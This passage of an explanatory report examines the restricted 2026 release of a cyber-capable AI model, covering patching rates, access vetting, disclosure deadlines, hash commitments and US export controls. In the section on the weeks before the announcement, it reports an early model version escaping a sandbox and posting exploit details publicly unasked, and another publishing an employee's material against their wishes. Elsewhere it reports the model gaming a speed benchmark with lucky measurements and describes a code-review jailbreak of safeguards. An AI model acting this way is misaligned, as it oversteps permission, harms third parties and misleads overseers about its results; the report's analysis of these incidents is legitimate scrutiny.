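|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2% | 5% | 16% |
| Three months | 10% | 27% | 66% |
| Six months | 18% | 47% | 88% |
| Twelve months | 33% | 72% | 99% |

At the slowest patching rate, even a year's head start leaves two-thirds of the flaws unpatched. Tripling the patching rate helps more than doubling the head start from six months to twelve. Paying for maintainers' time may therefore protect more people than restricting the model for longer.

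A patch also protects only those who install it. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed just 26% of the flaws it detected from a US government list of flaws attackers are known to use (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). If the same share applied here, a six-month head start at the slowest rate would protect users from about 5% of the flaws.

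However, maintainers can fix the most dangerous flaws first, which reduces risk by more than the share of flaws patched would indicate. By 22 May they had patched 14% of the reported high- or critical-severity flaws, compared with 6% of all reported flaws. An unpatched flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it, and a different model may find different flaws.

VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with finding 442 flaws that have public identification numbers, and attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number exploited would also be low if maintainers had fixed most of the flaws before attackers learned of them. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

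### How soon others caught up

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that they might release these models without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI caught up faster. Its GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated networks in April, though not on the hardest exploit tests. GPT-6 Astra overtook Mythos Preview at building exploits by September, about five months after Anthropic's announcement. But OpenAI is only one company, and it restricted Astra's cyber abilities. Google's Fairwind programme suggests that Google also considers its best model strong enough to need vetted users, but that is not a test result.

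Anthropic itself shortened the period in which the public had no such model by releasing Fable 5 a week after the prediction. From then on, the public's protection depended on Fable's filters.

Open-weight models matter most for the prediction, because none of these restrictions work on them. The Chinese company Moonshot, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models, released Kimi K3 in July. It scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, close to the 157.7 of Claude Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks older. Fable 5's score was 5.2 points higher than Kimi K3's. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, closing that gap would take

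5.2 / 14 ≈ 0.37 years, or about four and a half months

That would put a Kimi model level with Fable 5 around the end of November, near the early end of Anthropic's range. Hacking ability could take longer to match. Opus 4.8 was far behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, and Kimi K3 may have been too. We can't determine this from general scores, since Opus 5 also trailed Mythos 5 at exploits despite similar general ability.

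### Who gets access, and who decides

Glasswing first helped organisations that were mostly already important, while smaller ones faced the same attackers without the model. Smaller organisations do benefit when a partner fixes software they also use. If a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in a browser, a village school gets the update too. But a regional hospital with its own booking system still has to find someone to check it, because no one else uses that software. The Defense tier and Claude Security now offer such organisations access, though both came months after the first partners had it.

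Access also differs between countries. Anthropic's partners in June came from more than 15 countries, which left out most of the world. When the US government later lifted export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that it had restored access to the model for a set of US organisations.

Small and new open-source projects have a similar problem. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says that brand-new projects do not usually qualify and that the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is reasonable, since a volunteer who cannot handle ten reports would not benefit from 50, but it means the projects with the fewest people get the least help.

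Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits for open-source security, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The credits pay for the use of Claude, which can draft patches and automate some of the checking, but maintainers still have to decide whether a patch is safe to include.

A harder objection is that private companies now decide who may use an important means of defence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells security products that run on the restricted model. Defenders whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days or try OpenAI and Google, so no single company controls all access. Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's work through its public ledger, as VulnCheck and Cornelißen did. But outsiders have no comparable record of applications, so they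 cannot tell whether Anthropic treats competitors, foreign organisations or critics fairly.

Finally, vetting achieves little if approved users pass their access on. The NCSC has reported that attackers use illegally resold access to AI models, though it is not clear whether these include any restricted models. From 15 December, Anthropic will require members of the Defense tier to use a login method that resists phishing, and will no longer let them use long-lived access keys, which a thief could copy or sell.

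## What developers publish about a model they restrict

Anyone can test a public model and compare the results with the developer's claims. When only selected organisations can use a model, everyone else depends on what the developer, its partners and its testers publish. The most convincing evidence is often the most dangerous to publish. For example, a working exploit for an unpatched browser would prove that a model can attack browsers, but criminals could use it too. If the developer says only that the model has found thousands of serious flaws, attackers learn almost nothing, but outsiders can't check the claim.

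### Scores and examples in the Mythos Preview card

Test scores are fairly safe to publish, because an attacker can learn from them that a model is good at hacking but not how to hack anything. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos Preview that the model solved 35 capture-the-flag exercises from the Cybench benchmark in all ten attempts at each. It scored 83% on CyberGym, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

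Scores are hard to interpret unless the developer also describes how it ran the test. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 later that month, it listed a CyberGym score of 73.8% for Opus 4.6, about seven points higher than it had reported earlier. The model was the same, so Anthropic had almost certainly changed how it ran the test. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 16 points to about nine with the newer figure, though Mythos Preview might also have scored higher under the new conditions.

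The card gives more detail about the 181 working exploits that Mythos Preview wrote for Firefox. That figure counts successful attempts rather than different attacks, and almost every one used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In total it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which separates a compromised web page from the rest of the computer, so it did not show that any of the exploits would get through a complete browser's defences. Anthropic could publish these details safely because Mozilla had already fixed the flaws.

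Opus 4.6 had found the crashes, but *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes the result as "181 usable attacks" built from flaws that Mythos had found.

Anthropic also published examples of Mythos Preview's failures. In one, the model was asked to make a piece of code run faster. After making real improvements, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. In another test, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program. A company that only wanted to impress would have little reason to publish these cases. Anthropic considered its examples of failed research work representative, but it chose them partly because they were easy to share, so outsiders cannot tell how common such failures are.

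### The research behind the jump

Anthropic is most secretive about how it made the model. It attributes the jump to advances by human researchers but considers the details too sensitive to publish. It even removed technical details from an example in which the model made mistakes in a tutorial about AI chips. This secrecy protects Anthropic's lead and may also protect the public, because a competitor that learned the method could build a similar model and release it without safeguards.

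However, Anthropic's main argument against a dangerous acceleration depends on this secret. Outside reviewers received more information, but the part of the card that Anthropic cites for this review describes tests of the model without reporting whether the reviewers agreed with the company's conclusion. A named reviewer could confirm in one sentence, without revealing what the advance was, that people had made it. That would have very little downside for Anthropic and would give the public a reason to believe the company.

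The card also doesn't name some testers. One unnamed group found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. AISI published a very similar result under its own name, and its account is much better evidence because readers know who ran the test, what the network lacked and how often the model failed.

### Six weeks before the announcement

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour review. In March, an accidental leak revealed that the model existed. Anthropic announced the model and published its card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

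Early versions of the model posed risks before the announcement. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Another early version published an employee's technical material online against their wishes. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. It had also shared them with some users outside the company.

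These incidents are a good reason to tell the public earlier, since a model that only employees use can still affect other people. Earlier notice would also have given software maintainers time to prepare for a large number of reports. However, Anthropic had tested the model much less by February, so it could have said little with confidence. An announcement might also have attracted attempts to steal the model and given competitors a reason to hurry.

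OpenAI later showed, with its early warning about GPT-6 Astra, that a developer can alert the public before it has all the answers. When a developer first gives a model to most of its staff, it could similarly disclose that the model is well above the previous trend and name the dangers it is testing for. This notice would be in addition to anything the law requires it to report to governments. The March leak strengthens the case for such a notice, because Anthropic lost control of the timing anyway.

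### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

A model's discoveries need more care than its scores. Security researchers usually handle them through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the software's maintainers about a flaw privately and publish it after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes roughly these steps:

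1. A human security researcher checks that the model's finding is real.
2. Anthropic sends the maintainers a private report, states that AI found the flaw, and includes a possible patch if it has one. Before it sends many reports to one project, it tries to agree on a manageable pace.
3. If the maintainers do not reply, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator, who helps finders and maintainers reach each other.
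4. Anthropic makes the flaw public when a patch comes out or the deadline passes, whichever happens first. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days.
5. After a patch, Anthropic usually waits before it publishes the full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

Anthropic says it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it had reported by 2 November directly to maintainers, without the usual check by an outside security firm. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

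OpenAI also has a security engineer review each finding and reports it privately, but its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. The company usually publishes only with the maintainers' consent. It can make an exception if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainers do not respond, or publication is essential to the public interest.

| | Anthropic, reports sent in 2026 | Anthropic, reports sent from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
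|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days | No fixed deadline |
| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days | No fixed deadline |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days | May publish without consent |
| No reply from the maintainers | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | May tell other organisations or the public |
| Wait between a patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days | No fixed period |

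Both companies expect AI to find many more flaws, but they have drawn opposite conclusions about disclosure deadlines. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) argues that more numerous and complex bugs may take longer to fix, which favours open-ended timelines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that if one model can find a flaw, another probably will too, so the flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days. Anthropic also expects AI to help maintainers write fixes faster.

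OpenAI's experience supports the point about secrecy. Its *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The security company Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported the flaws.

The best deadline depends on how often this happens. Suppose other people have a 2% chance each month of finding a particular flaw. Over three months, the chance that someone finds it is about 6%, so a long deadline is not very risky. If the monthly chance is 20%, the three-month figure is

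1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

A 30-day deadline would reduce it to 20%. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common but doesn't give a rate, which outsiders would need to judge the new deadlines.

A shorter deadline also helps only if maintainers can meet it. If they can't, Anthropic will reveal to attackers an unpatched flaw that perhaps nobody else had found. This could happen often, since maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the reported flaws by November. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that some serious flaws have already remained unpatched past a deadline three times as long. Anthropic had not published these flaws and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The delay may have protected users, but a deadline puts less pressure on maintainers if the company does not enforce it.

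Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems. The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, and Zorz notes that Anthropic did not specify a deadline for them.

Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, is also shortening its disclosure deadline. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026) in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. That gives maintainers a year longer to adapt than Anthropic does, which seems wise while so many reported flaws are waiting for a fix.

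Finders also have to decide who should know about a flaw before the public does. In the PHP case, Cloudflare, which protects many websites, helped prepare defences in advance. Early warnings like this can protect people who haven't yet installed a patch, but each additional recipient could leak the details. OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage response plan based on the PHP case. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the plan lets maintainers decide who learns first. Maintainers know best who depends on their software, though volunteer maintainers may need help reaching all its users.

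### What a hash can prove

Someone who finds a flaw can publish the hash, or fingerprint, of a document describing it while the flaw is still secret. Releasing the document after the flaw is fixed then proves that the finder already had it when the hash was published.

Carlini and colleagues published 15 such hashes when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They covered attacks on web browsers, flaws in cryptography software and a way past a phone's lock screen, among other things. This method has to prevent two kinds of cheating. Attackers must not be able to work out the document from the hash, and the company must not be able to prepare two documents with the same hash and later reveal whichever suits it better. The hashes were 224 bits long, so finding a matching pair by trial and error would take about

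2¹¹² ≈ 5 × 10³³ attempts

which is far beyond any existing computer. An attacker could still guess a very short or predictable document and hash the guess, but a detailed technical report has too many possible wordings.

Outsiders can't judge a document's quality from its hash, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could even be empty. Once Anthropic releases a document, outsiders can check whether the flaw is real, but they can't tell from the hash whether a model found it or how much help the model had.

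Anthropic has since extended the method to a public ledger with 7,349 entries. Each hash covers a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, its severity and a fingerprint of the demonstration attack. At first, readers see only the hash and a date. The severity appears after Anthropic has reported the flaw, and the name of the project appears when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Without this rule, a company could publish hashes of thousands of guesses and keep only the correct ones.

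The ledger's dates are its weak point because they come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic explains that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash, so an outsider needs an old copy of the ledger to prove when Anthropic made a commitment. Anthropic could solve this problem by having an independent service record each new version.

### Attacks on cryptography

Some flaws have no quick patch. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* presented two attacks on the mathematics of encryption, both found by Mythos Preview. The first targets HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that was designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The second targets a weakened version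 of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but still completely impractical.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, consulted academics to confirm the results, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then published two full papers, with working code for the HAWK attack and the chain of thought that led to the main idea behind the AES attack. Publishing these carried little risk because nobody was using HAWK to protect real data and full-strength AES was unaffected.

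Anyone can test the HAWK attack because it runs from start to finish. But the AES attack cannot be run in practice, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking an idea that Mythos Preview had found in about a week. Anthropic delayed publishing details of some later results, including a practical attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, until it understood them better. Waiting is sensible when nobody is in danger. But if AI finds possible attacks faster than experts can check them, researchers may have to decide whether to warn people about an attack before they know whether it works.

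A serious attack on a cipher already in use would be much harder to handle. Maintainers can often repair a program within weeks, but replacing a cipher means updating every device that uses it, which can take years. Replacing it also does not protect messages an attacker has already recorded. A 30-day deadline would therefore expose users long before they could switch, while years of secrecy would work only if no other model found the same attack.

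Anthropic raised this problem but did not propose a procedure, writing that academics, governments and industry should help find an answer. Its choice of early recipients shows one difficulty, since people worldwide rely on the same ciphers and most of them live outside the US.

### Publishing the tests

Outsiders can check a developer's scores more easily if the developer also publishes the tests. Anthropic worked with three universities on CryptanalysisBench, which measures how well models attack ciphers. Cheng and colleagues also released the data and software for SCONE-bench, the test in which models steal simulated funds from smart contracts. The release revealed no new flaws because the test uses past thefts.

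Other researchers can use these tools to test public models, but they can't repeat the tests on Mythos Preview without access to it. For ExploitBench, Anthropic therefore gave its transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who checked the results. Reviewers can find cheating and scoring errors in the transcripts, but they depend on the company to send every run.

Publishing a test can also cause problems. Its answers can end up in the training data of later models, and software that automatically checks whether an attack worked could help someone train a model to attack. AISI avoids both problems by keeping its cyber ranges private, but outsiders have to trust its description of them. A good compromise is to keep current tasks private and publish old ones once they become too easy, so that experts can at least judge the tester's methods.

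### Is it marketing?

Critics including Schneier and Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, have described announcements like Anthropic's as marketing. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that news reports repeated the claim of thousands of zero-days, but the 244-page card uses the word "thousands" only once, and not about flaws. The card's section on hacking has no count or list of zero-days and no false-alarm rate.

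Some of this information was in the technical post Anthropic published on the same day. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had found thousands of additional flaws of high or critical severity, but admitted that the severity was uncertain and that some of their claims were hard to verify. They based their estimate on 198 reports reviewed by human experts, who gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

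By late May, reviewers agreed with only 62% of the model's high or critical ratings. This figure and the April one do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the estimate from the April sample was too high. The critics were right that this headline went well beyond what anyone could check.

The claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at building exploits and attacking simulated networks has held up much better. AISI and ExploitBench supported it, and neither was selling the model. An announcement can be both good advertising and true, so checking which claims outsiders have confirmed is more useful than guessing at the company's motives.

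Glasswing's partners were using the model on their own software, so they could have settled some of the dispute sooner, but they had signed confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that the partners had originally asked for these agreements, and that Anthropic later changed its policy to let them share their findings with other companies and the public. Companies have good reasons to hide unpatched flaws, but the partners could have published how many of the model's reports were false alarms without naming any flaw.

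### Outside testers and the right to publish

Independent testers can check claims that are too dangerous to publish in full. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. Government testers are particularly useful for assessing hacking and weapons abilities, because they can work with secret information and have nothing to sell. They still depend on the developer for early access, and they may have little time. The outside tests of Mythos Preview's research ability, for example, used an early version and were so short that Anthropic treated the results as a minimum.

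Testers' freedom to publish matters as much as their access to the model. Anthropic writes in its card that METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before release and that it took their findings into account, but it does not report those findings in the section on the tests. AISI, by contrast, published its own evaluation, including the model's failure to get through a simulated network.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, describes an arrangement that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced agreements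 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish their own reports on the subjects OpenAI has agreed to let them study, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators can investigate what published scores don't cover, such as what a model does during internal use or whether people really made a secret research advance. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report on a company's security could otherwise help someone break in. But an evaluator should be able to say where the company removed something and whether the omission changes the conclusion. Delays need a limit too, because a warning about a model is much less useful once the model is on sale. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back may find it hard to refuse.

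## When governments take part in the decision

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and three days later the US government forced the company to withdraw it. Until then, American developers had decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom, and the government had mainly tested models that companies chose to share. Over the summer the government also began to influence when models were released and who could use them first, although Congress had passed no law on the subject.

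### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access.

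The order gives the government access for up to 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners", not before its public release, as many summaries say. Partners can get access much earlier than the public. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public got Fable 5.

Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order invokes no statute, and that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order nevertheless creates a government benchmark for identifying when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

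The administration finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials withheld all 60 pages they had found, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July.

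Officials cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal communications. They have good reason to classify the test itself, since developers could train their models to score just below a known threshold. The reasons for withholding which companies take part or how long a review lasts are less clear. The exemption for internal communications normally protects advice given before a decision, not a finished policy that agencies are applying.

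### The export controls of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters to stop chip makers selling to specific customers in China. It had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

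The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The stated criterion was therefore an unacceptable risk of diversion to those services, but the letter did not explain how the models created that risk.

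Both powers depend on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's position that it does a considerable stretch. Fable 5's users get answers but never see the weights or source code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that users can still copy much of a model's ability through distillation, but the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

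### What the Amazon researchers found

The government published no evidence. Most of what is known comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known.

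Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, adds that the report came from Amazon researchers and that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

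Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a much more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, Mythos 5. If so, the danger was serious, because Mythos 5 was far better at building exploits than any model the public could use.

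Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the examples in the report added nothing to what attackers could already do. It doesn't show how much a determined person could have got from the same technique. Publishing the report now that Anthropic has blocked the technique would do much to settle the matter.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied it was based on a phone call and said it came from an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests models. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not given the letter the formal review they would give a licence application.

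### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter referred to "diversion risks" and concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place. It did not describe the safeguards, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. Anthropic described these organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

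Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. A plausible reason is that the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to three conditions: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change.

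Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is unclear why the old safeguards had justified a worldwide ban, and CAISI's own findings would help to explain this.

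Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and a large amount of computing power for testing and research. Testers need computing power, but they could become less independent if they get it from the company whose models they are testing.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next major model due for release. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to initially release it only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

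The offices used no legal power, and the only criterion reported was a general concern about security. OpenAI complied on 26 June but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

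OpenAI published its own test results with the preview. GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as much text, but it did not build a complete working attack on Chromium or Firefox by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below Critical. These results somewhat support a cautious release, but nobody outside the government knows whether officials relied on them.

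After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called this a green light, but a White House official disputed that, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

| Action | Legal power | Stated criterion | Evidence made public | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | General presidential authority, with no specific statute | Cyber ability above a threshold set by the NSA | None | The threshold, the framework and its participants |
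| Export controls, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act and a rule on military intelligence | Risk of diversion to foreign intelligence services | None from the government | The Amazon report and the government's assessment |
| Partial approval, 26 June | The same | "Appropriate safeguards" for trusted partners | None | How officials chose the partners and judged the safeguards |
| End of the controls, 30 June | The same | Anthropic's new commitments | Anthropic's summary of its fix and of CAISI's view | CAISI's results and the agreed protocols |
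| Limit on GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July | None | Security concerns | OpenAI's own tests | The government's findings |

### Is it a licence?

Developers are still formally free to release a model without asking anyone, but OpenAI received its request within two weeks of seeing the government shut down a competitor's product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary" approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

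Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for their view. A congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, and Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway. A company that refuses a voluntary review therefore risks an export control. But the strength of this threat depends on a disputed legal theory, and no company has yet tested it by refusing a review.

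An ordinary licensing system would give companies published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The 2026 system offers none of these publicly, so developers have many of the burdens of licensing without its main protections.

### The case for involving the state

Governments have information that companies lack. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign group is trying to obtain a particular model, or that a military system could be broken into through an unpatched flaw of the kind a model can find. The agency can't always share this with a developer, let alone publish it.

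Developers also don't bear most of the cost of a mistake. Suppose that releasing a model a month early earns a company $300 million, but brings a 2% chance of attacks that do $50 billion of damage to others:

expected damage = 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion

The early release would do society more harm than good, but the company would still profit unless the victims could make it pay for the harm. A regulator can take all of these harms into account.

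Competitive pressure makes the problem worse, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its commitment to pause. A rule for every developer would remove much of that pressure, but an order against a single company does not, because its customers can switch to a competitor's model. While Fable 5 was offline, for example, they could move to GPT-5.5.

Even Anthropic, while protesting against the June order, repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. It objected to how officials had used their power.

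### The case against it

Secrecy makes mistakes hard to find and correct. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance. Rep. Liccardo's office warned in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), that the action raised important questions for the whole industry. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

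It also makes favouritism possible. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back a company's model while a competitor linked to the president's family goes ahead. There is no public evidence that either has happened, and the administration restricted OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Without published reasons, neither Anthropic nor the government can show whether the dispute influenced the export controls.

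Restrictions delay defenders too. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls within two days, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The direct harm was probably small. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and at the recent rate open-source maintainers patch only about 2% of their outstanding flaws in that time. The controls also did not cover Anthropic's other models. Unpredictability may do more harm, since a hospital or a bank will hesitate to build its defences around a model that can be withdrawn suddenly.

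Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. A two-week delay adds little to that risk, but a long or uncertain review could push foreign customers towards open-weight models, which no government can switch off.

### What European and state laws require

The EU and two American states have taken the more conventional approach of publishing rules that apply to every large developer. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, secure it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

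A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, sets out the details. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time they put the model on the EU market. They have to publish much less. The Act requires a public summary of the training data, and the code calls for them to publish summaries of the framework and model report only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

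California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of any role outside evaluators played. They may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

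| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
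| Can the regulator stop a release? | Not in advance, but it can restrict or recall a model | No | No |

The European Commission has by far the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million, which might change a decision about a release, whereas a fine of $1 million would not.

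California's law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so safety policies that used to be voluntary are now enforceable to some extent. The developer can still change its policy, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

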